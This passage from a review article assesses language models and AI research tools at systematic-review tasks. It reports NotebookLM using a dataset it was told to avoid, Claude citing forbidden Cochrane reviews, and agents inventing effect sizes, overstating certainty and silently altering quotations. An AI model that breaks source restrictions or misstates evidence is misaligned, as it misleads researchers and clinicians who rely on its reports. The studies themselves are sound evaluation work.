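There is better evidence that different models drop the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues' main experiment used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. They replaced the authors' names and publication years and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short reviews and opinion pieces, each citing at most 10 papers from a random set of 30. Every paper came up about 30 times for each model, so a model that chose at random would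 have cited all of them at least once. Instead, every model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited.

Of the papers on offer, 19% were not cited by any of the 11 models. If each model had independently picked a third of the papers, that figure would be about 1%. The models tended to cite papers on core methods and leave out applied work, such as a paper on 3D object detection. Eight human experts showed no detectable shared preference, but they completed only 53 of the 120 tasks, and one person did most of those.

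This preference had little effect in the pilot runs without a limit, and a systematic review should include every eligible study, however central it is. But deep research agents that name only about five articles are in effect working under a limit. The systems in MetaSyn also missed many of the same articles. If their misses had been unrelated, the 12 combinations of system and search engine would together have listed more than 99% of the reference articles. They listed 75.7%, although they had retrieved 95.0%. Merging the lists from several models would therefore recover some of the missing studies, but about one in five reference articles would still be left out even though at least one system had retrieved it. The shared misses may reflect a common preference, as in the citation experiment, or abstracts that give every model too little information.

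The evidence conflicts on whether models favor recent studies. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models that generated reference lists favored recent, highly cited papers in prestigious journals. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), most models chose older papers than human authors did when citing contrasting work. The gap was statistically significant for four models, ranging from 1.6 to 3.1 years. Both results concern references for ordinary papers, and a paper's age is often related to how well known it is. When Alemohammad and colleagues separated the two by assigning years at random, the year explained less than 2% of the differences in how often GPT-5 mini cited a paper.

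A study's place in the prompt might also matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that models answered questions more accurately when the relevant document came first or last than when it was in the middle. *ARC* (2025) reports that when models summarized long legal cases, every model covered the beginning and end better than the middle.

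Newer models seem less sensitive to order when they choose among abstracts. The order of the 30 papers explained only 1.5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's choices, and moving the reference articles to the front of a 200-article prompt raised GPT-5.4's score in MetaSyn by 0.2 percentage points. The second test was less demanding because many of those articles were already near the top of the usual search results. Neither test used full trial reports, which would put far more text between the first study and the last.

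## Conclusions compared with those of published reviews

The conclusions in MetaSyn's reports often differed from the published ones, but the reports had also left out many of the studies the reviewers used, so the comparison is a poor measure of how well a model reasons from the evidence it has. Other researchers test this directly by giving models the reviewers' studies and comparing the conclusions.

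### Counting trials and weighting them

A summary reports what each study found. In a synthesis, reviewers also decide how much weight to give each result, whether conflicting results differ by more than chance, and how certain the combined answer is.

Suppose five trials compare a drug with placebo for depression. The effects below are in standard deviations of the symptom score, and negative values favor the drug. With n patients in each group, the standard error is about √(2/n).

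| Trial | Patients per group | Effect | Standard error | Inverse-variance weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 32 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 5% |
| B | 32 | −0.55 | 0.25 | 5% |
| C | 200 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 30% |
| D | 200 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 30% |
| E | 200 | +0.03 | 0.10 | 30% |

Only the two small trials had statistically significant results, so a writer who counts significant results would call the evidence mixed. A writer who counts the direction of each result could report that four of the five trials favored the drug. Both statements are true, and both would pass a citation audit. However, when the trials are weighted by inverse variance, the combined effect is −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.04), so any benefit is probably small.

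Reviewers would also ask why the small trials found such different effects, since small trials with large effects are a common sign of publication bias. A random-effects analysis doubles the small trials' share of the weight to 20% and gives −0.13 (−0.31 to 0.06). Reviewers would need judgment to choose between the two analyses and to decide how far to lower the certainty rating.

### MedEvidence

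*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test built from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Annotators turned individual findings into 284 questions, each comparing an outcome under two treatments. The model receives the studies behind the finding and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. Random guessing would therefore be right 20% of the time. The annotators kept a question only if studies with at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis reported usable numbers.

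Of the 24 models in this May 2025 test, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%). GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Every model missed the same 53 questions, or 19% of the total.

Some of the lowest scores reflect formatting. Eight models gave valid answers to fewer than 60% of the questions, and one of them, OpenBioLLM 8B, gave no valid answers and scored zero. Among valid answers, 58% were correct on average.

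Medical fine-tuning usually lowered accuracy and never raised it, but all four medical models were among those eight, so they may have become worse at following instructions rather than at weighing evidence. Training a model to reason at length had no consistent effect. DeepSeek V3 beat its reasoning counterpart, R1, but a Llama model trained on R1's output beat the ordinary version. Accuracy rose substantially as models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, then leveled off.

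Accuracy also rose with the certainty of the evidence. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, lack skepticism toward weak studies. But part of the trend follows from the study's design, because "uncertain effect" is the right answer mainly when the evidence is poor, and even the better models rarely chose it. Asking models to grade each study before answering did not remove the trend, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%.

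DeepSeek V3 gave the review's answer on 92% of questions when every study, taken alone, supported that answer, and on 41% when none did. The 92% is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also judged which answer each study supported, so on a question with only one study it was in effect answering the same question twice.

One question that every model missed was whether surgical drains affect the rate of lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form after lymph node surgery. DeepSeek V3 treated the two trials as contradictory and answered "uncertain effect", whereas the reviewers combined them and found no significant difference. Another was how daily COVID-19 testing compares with isolation for school contacts. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" based on a rate ratio of 0.96, but the reviewers called the effect uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and many schools lacked test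 results for staff.

No model reached 60% even on questions with a single study, so combining studies is not the only difficulty. Models read single trials well when the task is simpler. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, GPT-o1 classified 250 cancer trials as positive or negative with an F1 of 0.97 from the title and abstract. MedEvidence also requires models to judge whether to believe the result. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a similar divide in research on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts on structured questions about single papers, but still needed to improve at critiquing methods and spotting contradictions.

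### Results with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of MedEvidence with 2026 models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-5 beat the much smaller GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6% on questions from systematic reviews. Both did worse at rating the quality of evidence and detecting discrepancies. They did better on frequently cited reviews, which suggests that they were partly recalling answers.

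Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, had models from 2025 write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the included studies. Three LLM judges scored the conclusions from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 with the abstracts and 2.90 without them, when it worked through sub-questions from memory. It had also helped choose the test set by rating which conclusions followed from the abstracts, which may have favored it. Medical training helped slightly here, as MedGemma scored 2.72 and the general Gemma model scored 2.58.

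When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract, all the models' scores fell to about 1. They call this a failure to reject false evidence. In the experiments on citation faithfulness, however, following an altered source was evidence that the model had used it. Reviewers also follow the studies unless they have a reason to doubt them, and a reversed abstract may not contain one.

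The largest successor, SciConBench, covers much newer models but makes them find the evidence themselves. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and blocked access to the reviews. An LLM judge splits each answer into single facts. Precision is the share of those facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall is the share of the review's own conclusions that the answer covers. These are four of the seven models from September 2026, tested on up to 185 recent reviews:

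| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The best score in the original test, which used an earlier set of reviews, was 0.34 for OpenAI's o3-deep-research, so there has been some progress. Low precision does not mean that most of the facts are false. When GPT-5.1 answered from memory in the original test, its answers averaged 47 facts, compared with about 11 in a Cochrane conclusion. The reviews supported 37% of its facts, contradicted 4% (almost two per answer) and neither supported nor contradicted the rest, many of which may be true.

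Jung and colleagues also read 20 agent logs and found synthesis errors in 18, such as overstating very uncertain evidence or inventing effect sizes. Only six had errors in retrieving or choosing sources.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) separates the direction of a conclusion from its certainty. Four open-weight agents answered 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. In one condition, they could find and read the review itself. Of the 639 answers from agents that read it, essentially all had the right direction, but 114 (18%) were worded too strongly. Under the scoring rules, an answer should say "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty. The agents often named the right certainty level but then stated the effect as a plain fact.

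Almost half of the overstatements in the whole test were plain claims of little or no difference. Gumus leaves physicians to decide whether those should count as overstatements, and they have not yet finished reviewing the scoring rules. When the agents could not see the review, most of the failed answers in a coded sample understated the certainty instead.

Expert ratings are more favorable. In *DeepER-Med* (2026), 11 experts rated the answers that a new research system and three existing ones gave to 100 medical questions. They judged 77 of the new system's answers highly accurate, compared with 69 for the best of the others. An expert can accept a correct answer that covers different points from a published conclusion, but SciConBench's scoring would penalize that answer.

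### Broader claims than the study made

A model can also distort a synthesis by overstating individual studies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared models' summaries of research with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a claim as broadened if the summary made one of three changes:

- It dropped a limit on who or what the result applied to, for example by turning a finding about the study's participants into one about patients in general.
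- It changed the past tense to the present, so that "did not result in" became "does not".
- It turned a description into a recommendation.

For instance, one trial found that dulaglutide, tested at two dose levels, improved blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them, without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

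The comparison with human summaries used 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The nearly fivefold figure given earlier is an odds ratio (4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), which exaggerates the difference in frequency when broad claims are common. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad claim, this ratio would mean that 68% of the models' summaries had one, a little more than twice the share. The comparison also covered only GPT models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, whose summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals.

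Most models made broad claims more often when asked to be accurate. The table shows the share of summaries that contained a broad claim. The models summarized 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained such a claim.

| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

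Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but they did not test this. Making the models' word choice less random reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

The definition is strict, because a present-tense claim can be justified. For example, after weighing all the trials, Cochrane authors write that a vaccine "reduces cases of cholera". A model that writes the same sentence from one trial has not weighed the others.

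Nobody appears to have replicated the study directly. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpreted unquantified claims more broadly than scientists may intend, which may explain the study's results. The October 2026 audit of research agents also found frequent overstatement in newer models, but it used a different measure.

### Reviews of qualitative research

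Some reviews combine interviews and observations instead of numbers, so they have no pooled estimate to check a model against. Reviewers look for themes across the studies and may develop explanations that no single study contains.

Pizard, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis*, ran two trials in software engineering. In each, a researcher used language models to repeat an unpublished manual synthesis, which the models could not have seen in training. Because the researchers gave the models whole articles without extracting the findings first, they had no table for tracing a theme back to its studies. The team then examined its own notes, recordings and model logs for problems. This approach can reveal practical difficulties but cannot give an error rate.

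Human-written reviews also set a weak standard. Pizard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers could not identify the synthesis method in 274 of 328 software engineering reviews. A model given such reviews as examples would have no clear method to follow.

### When the published review may be wrong

Human reviews of the same question also disagree with each other, so a mismatch with one of them does not prove that the model is wrong. One question that all 24 models missed in MedEvidence is based on a single trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. DeepSeek V3 reported that the drug significantly reduced fatigue, but the review's answer was "no difference". The score alone does not show whether the model misread the trial or the reviewers analyzed it differently.

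Published conclusions also change. The main conclusion had changed for 11 (38%) of Gumus's 29 questions that had a comparable earlier version of the review. New trials may explain many of these changes, but a test based on the earlier versions would now mark some correct answers wrong.

Some of the measured disagreement comes from the scoring itself. When two doctors checked facts for Jung's team, they agreed only 69% of the time on whether the review supported, contradicted or did not support a fact. A Cochrane review's own conclusion scores an F1 of 0.95 under SciConBench's method, so the scoring error is small when the answer is a perfect match. An independent human team would write a different conclusion and score lower, but nobody has measured how much lower.

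Reasonable disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches between the models' conclusions and those of published reviews. Hamilton's reanalysis of 10 reviews reversed none of their conclusions. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 72%, but that is still above DeepSeek V3's 62%. The comparison is rough because Hamilton's team worked from full reports, while MedEvidence had the full text of only 114 of its 329 studies.

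The models' errors also tend toward overstatement. Gumus found 202 answers worded too strongly and 55 worded too weakly, whereas ordinary differences of opinion should be more balanced. Differences of opinion cannot explain invented effect sizes either.

One remedy is to remove disputed questions. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) describes a test of whether models can tell real conflicts between studies from apparent ones. Two reviewers checked 5,000 proposed questions and agreed on about 88% of their judgments. They and a language model then removed the doubtful questions, leaving 3,602. This makes the answers more reliable but probably makes the test easier, because disputed questions are often those that need the most judgment.

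The models could be compared with a second human team that answered the MedEvidence questions from the same documents. DeepSeek V3 matched 62% of the published answers, which is 38 percentage points below a perfect score. If the second team matched 85%, the model would be 23 points behind that team.

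## Commercial tools tested on a fully catalogued literature

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial products on a subject whose literature Schultz had already catalogued. Few tests of AI-written reviews have both a complete list of the relevant literature, so that omissions can be counted, and assessors who know the subject well enough to spot a plausible error.

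The catalogued literature is on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. For a review published in 2025, Schultz and two coauthors searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume". They found 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. They classed 18 as substantial, meaning that the plume was the article's subject or integral to its argument, and the other 84 as passing mentions.

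### Searching for the 102 articles

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the tools in July and August 2026. They gave five of the tools the same request to find every article containing the phrase. Two of the five are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate its browser.

| Tool | Model | Articles found |
|---|---|---:|
| Codex (coding agent) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
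| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude web interface, research mode | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |
| NotebookLM | Gemini 3.5 | Not scored |

Together the five tools found 57 of the 102 articles. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial ones. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the rest. The researchers did not score NotebookLM's search because it had used the public dataset behind the 2025 review, despite an instruction not to.

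Every article the five tools named was already among the 102. This is some evidence that the human list is close to complete, at least for articles the tools could reach.

Systematic reviews rarely require an exact-phrase search. Many of the plume articles use the phrase only in the body, so a tool has to search full texts to find them. Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar returned 183. The low counts therefore depend heavily on which texts a tool could open.

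The product ranking is also weak evidence. The researchers ran each tool once, did not control logins and browser settings uniformly, and used entry-level paid plans, which limit how much a deep research product may search. Results can vary greatly between runs. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test in which deep research agents each searched five times for older papers on a heart muscle protein. Claude Opus 4.8 found between 37% and 74% of the papers on an expert list, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 5% and 37%.

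### What a library login changed

To measure the effect of library access, the researchers ran Codex and Claude Code twice with the same prompt, first without it and then after signing in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. The counts by period below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Published | Articles | Codex, before login | Codex, after | Claude Code, before login | Claude Code, after |
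|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before 2000 | 18 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| 2000–2019 | 57 | 21 | 49 | 5 | 47 |
| 2020 onward | 27 | 16 | 20 | 9 | 25 |
| Total | 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |

Before login, Codex found 27 more articles than Claude Code. After login, it was ahead by only 3, so most of the original gap probably came from which websites each agent could access. For example, the American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after one year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Before login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which wasn't blocked, found 8. Google Scholar also interrupted both agents' searches.

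Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform. Of the 62 articles there, Codex went from 21 to 53 and Claude Code from 12 to 53. Logging in gave the agents subscription access and got them past sites that had blocked them, and the test cannot separate the two effects. Each condition was run only once, so chance may explain part of the change, but Claude Code's gain of 63 percentage points is much larger than the spread between repeated runs in the heart protein test. Codex's gain of 39 points is only slightly larger than the widest spread there.

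Even with a subscription, a search cannot match a phrase inside articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005, because Wiley provides them only as scanned images. In the five original searches, the tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with 7 of 11 in other journals.

A reader who sees only the finished report cannot tell whether evidence is missing because no one has published it or because a website blocked the tool. A log of blocked pages would show where to search by hand.

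### Reading the articles

Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM then received PDFs of all 102 articles. Each tool filled in a table with 17 columns, including how the article used the term, what hazards it described, and a supporting quotation with its page number. Al Kalbani and colleagues could score only four columns against the 2025 review's database, and they checked the quotations with separate software.

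| Result | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Substantial articles recognized, of 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial, of 84 | 66 (79%) | 65 (77%) | 34 (40%) |
| Cohen's kappa for this classification | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Quotations that match the article word for word | 100 | 94 | 101 |
| Word-for-word quotations on the stated page | 100 | 42 | 98 |

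Codex recognized all 18 substantial articles, but it classed 84 of the 102 articles as substantial, and only 21% of those 84 were. A tool that labeled every article substantial would also have recognized all 18, and 18% of its labels would have been correct. Claude Code did better than Codex, with 35% of the articles it called substantial being so.

Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, because a term can be more or less integral to an argument. The researchers treated the published classification as correct and report no second human classification to compare it with. Codex may also have been better at telling the articles apart than its labels suggest. Of the 27 articles it cited in a later synthesis, 13 (48%) were substantial.

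On another question, NotebookLM flagged too many articles and Codex too few, though both had the same documents. The 2025 database marks seven articles as describing a prefrontal trough, a band of low pressure ahead of a cold front. NotebookLM identified six of them but also flagged 33 other articles. Codex flagged only one article, correctly, and missed the other six.

The quotations were much more reliable than the judgments. All of Codex's quotations were exact and on the right page, yet it misjudged four in five of the passing mentions. An exact quotation shows that the tool found the passage and saves a reviewer time, but the reviewer still has to decide what the passage means. NotebookLM altered seven quotations, dropping or changing words without marking the change. Its page numbers were a bigger problem in practice, because it gave the wrong page for more than half of its exact quotations.

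### Writing a synthesis

The same three tools wrote syntheses of the 102 articles, covering ten set themes such as the origin of the air and the areas of disagreement. Two experts rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A was Schultz, the lead author of the 2025 review, and Reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on it. For each theme, they scored five qualities from 1 to 5, including accuracy and insight.

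| | NotebookLM | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Words | 3,624 | 3,919 | 7,480 |
| Articles cited, of 102 | 41 | 27 | 79 |
| Substantial articles cited, of 18 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Accuracy, reviewer A | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy, reviewer B | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Insight, reviewer A | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Insight, reviewer B | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. Reviewer B scored accuracy more than a point higher each time, but reviewer A gave Claude Code 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight. The paper's conclusion that the experts found little insight fits reviewer B's scores better than reviewer A's.

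The two reviewers gave the same score only 24% of the time, partly because reviewer A scored almost a full point higher on average. Random scoring would have produced 20% agreement. Reviewer A ranked Claude Code first, while reviewer B ranked Codex first by a tenth of a point. These ratings cannot show which tool writes the best synthesis.

The prompt may have suppressed insight because it required a source and page for every claim and penalized unsupported statements, but did not include a request for interpretation. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that the low ratings may reflect the prompt as much as the tools. But the same complaint came up under a different prompt in *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, where two education researchers found that many reviews written by the older Gemini 1.5 Pro described earlier studies one after another without analyzing them.

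Strict instructions also did not prevent overconfidence. The prompt prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but NotebookLM's synthesis still included a claim of "absolute consensus". Reviewer A noted that all three tools used unusually strong language about areas of agreement.

Some of the errors would pass a citation audit. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, and several of the 102 articles support that description. But the original 1968 definition describes the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Confusion over this term was one of the main findings of the 2025 review. Another synthesis said that a warm conveyor belt, which is a current of warm air, brought cooler air.

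NotebookLM used only two direct quotations in its synthesis, and both were cited incorrectly. One had the wrong page number. The other came from a referee's comment on a manuscript, but NotebookLM attributed it to the published article.

For the last theme, the tools had to identify gaps in the research. Codex and Claude Code proposed several that were also in the 2025 review, such as tracing the origin of the air across many events and studying plumes that produce no storms. NotebookLM repeated gaps already stated in the articles. The similarity to the review is hard to interpret because the review had been public for more than a year and the models may have learned from it.

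### Searches for medical reviews

Medical reviews offer a broader test of search, and their authors have already looked for every eligible study. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) used Elicit Pro's review mode to repeat four published reviews in February and March 2025. The reviews covered vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit retrieved the 500 records it ranked most relevant and screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had corrected by hand.

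Elicit's average sensitivity was 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. The original reviews averaged 94.5%. Adding up the four reviews shows where Elicit lost the 195 publications that the human teams had included:

| Outcome | Publications | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not among the 500 records retrieved | 91 | 47% |
| Retrieved but rejected in screening | 34 | 17% |
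| Retrieved and accepted | 70 | 36% |

Elicit also found 11 eligible publications that the human teams had missed, including four fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase indexes. The 94.5% sensitivity for the human reviewers is therefore probably too high, because it accounts only for the omissions that Elicit found. Of the 81 eligible publications that Elicit accepted, the human teams had included 70, or 86%. This is an imperfect estimate of their sensitivity, because Elicit searches some journals that the medical databases leave out, so its finds are not quite a random sample of all eligible studies.

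Lau and Golder also report much higher precision for Elicit (41.8%) than for the original searches (7.6%), but Elicit's figure is based on the records left after automated screening, while the other is based on all the records the human teams had to screen. Before screening, about 115 of Elicit's 2,000 records (5.8%) were known to be eligible, so its search was no more precise than the human searches.

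Of the 91 publications that Elicit failed to retrieve, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searches, and 51 of those were open access, so paywalls do not explain most of the misses. Access matters more at the full-text stage because medical abstracts are usually free to search even when the articles are not free to read. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, which used Elicit in July 2026, reports that the tool lacked the full text of 10 of 20 candidate records. A reviewer retrieved six of the ten and kept three as related evidence.

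Later tests of general-purpose chatbots also found large gaps. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots to find primary studies for the questions in 20 new Cochrane reviews. They put each question to each chatbot 12 times, posing as a patient, a clinician or a researcher. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports a smaller test in cardiology, in which researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for exactly as many studies as each published review had included. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* reports a test on dental implants.

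| Tool and date of test | Reference list | Share found |
|---|---|---:|
| ChatGPT Deep Research, 2025 | 23 articles on dental implants | 48% |
| ChatGPT-5, 2025–26 | 59 studies in four cardiology reviews | 42% |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 442 studies in 20 Cochrane reviews | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, July 2026 | The same 442 studies | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | The same 442 studies | 17% |

The chatbots' scores depend partly on how many studies they listed. GPT-5.5 listed an average of 15.8 per answer and Gemini listed 3.9, while the Cochrane reviews included about 22 each. All 720 answers together named only 74% of the included studies, so longer lists would not have solved the whole problem. Posing as a researcher rather than a patient raised average sensitivity from 36% to 43%.

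Even these figures may overstate how well the chatbots did, because they could search the web and might have found the Cochrane reviews. Liu and colleagues instructed them in the prompt not to use reviews, but Claude mentioned a Cochrane review in 66 of its 240 answers. In 11 of those, it named the review that the researchers were using as the reference.

In Liu's test, the chatbots were more likely to find large trials. The odds that at least one answer named a trial rose by 50% with each doubling of its sample size. Open access made no significant difference. Missing mainly small trials would distort a combined effect less than the sensitivity suggests, but it would make publication bias harder to detect.

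Deep research agents do not clearly solve the problem. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited. In a repeat with three newer agents, the best found 25%.

### Elicit's own accuracy figures

In May 2026, Elicit announced that its search found 95% of the studies in Cochrane reviews. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and other staff of Elicit and the drug company Pfizer, describes the test behind the figure. The table compares their results with those of independent tests of earlier versions of Elicit.

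| Stage | Elicit and Pfizer, 2026 | Independent tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search: included studies retrieved | 95.0% | 53% (104 of 195) |
| Abstract screening: eligible studies kept | 96.9% | 67% (70 of 104) |
| Data extraction: correct answers | 95.6% | 81.4% (602 data points) |

The first two independent figures come from Lau and Golder's results, and the third from the test of Elicit on skin disease studies described earlier.

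Elicit has probably improved since early 2025, but differences between the search tests also favor the company's figure. Tang and colleagues used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as queries and looked only for included studies with a working digital identifier (DOI). This excludes some older and unpublished trials, which are often the hardest to find. The team also weighted every review equally, although the average review had only 8.5 included studies with a working DOI.

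Their abstract also omits how many results each search returned. Lau and Golder could retrieve only 500 records per question, whereas the current product can gather up to 40,000. A search can reach 95% sensitivity simply by returning more records, which then need screening. Elicit concedes that searching by meaning is less transparent and reproducible than searching by keyword, and it now offers both.

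When Elicit launched its review product in early 2025, it reported that its screening kept 93.6% of relevant papers from 58 published reviews. In Lau and Golder's test, from about the same time, it kept 67% (95% confidence interval about 58% to 76%). Elicit attributed half of the errors in its own test to badly generated criteria, but Lau and Golder had corrected theirs, so criteria are unlikely to explain the difference. Their reviews may have been harder to screen. Elicit also rejected studies because the abstract left a detail uncertain, such as the exact age range, whereas careful human screeners keep such studies.

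It also applied some simple rules inconsistently. In the physical activity review, it accepted nine studies published before 2015, although the criteria excluded them. It gave two copies of the same article different scores, accepting one and rejecting the other.

The 95.6% for extraction covers 319 questions about methods, participants and interventions. It includes no trial results.
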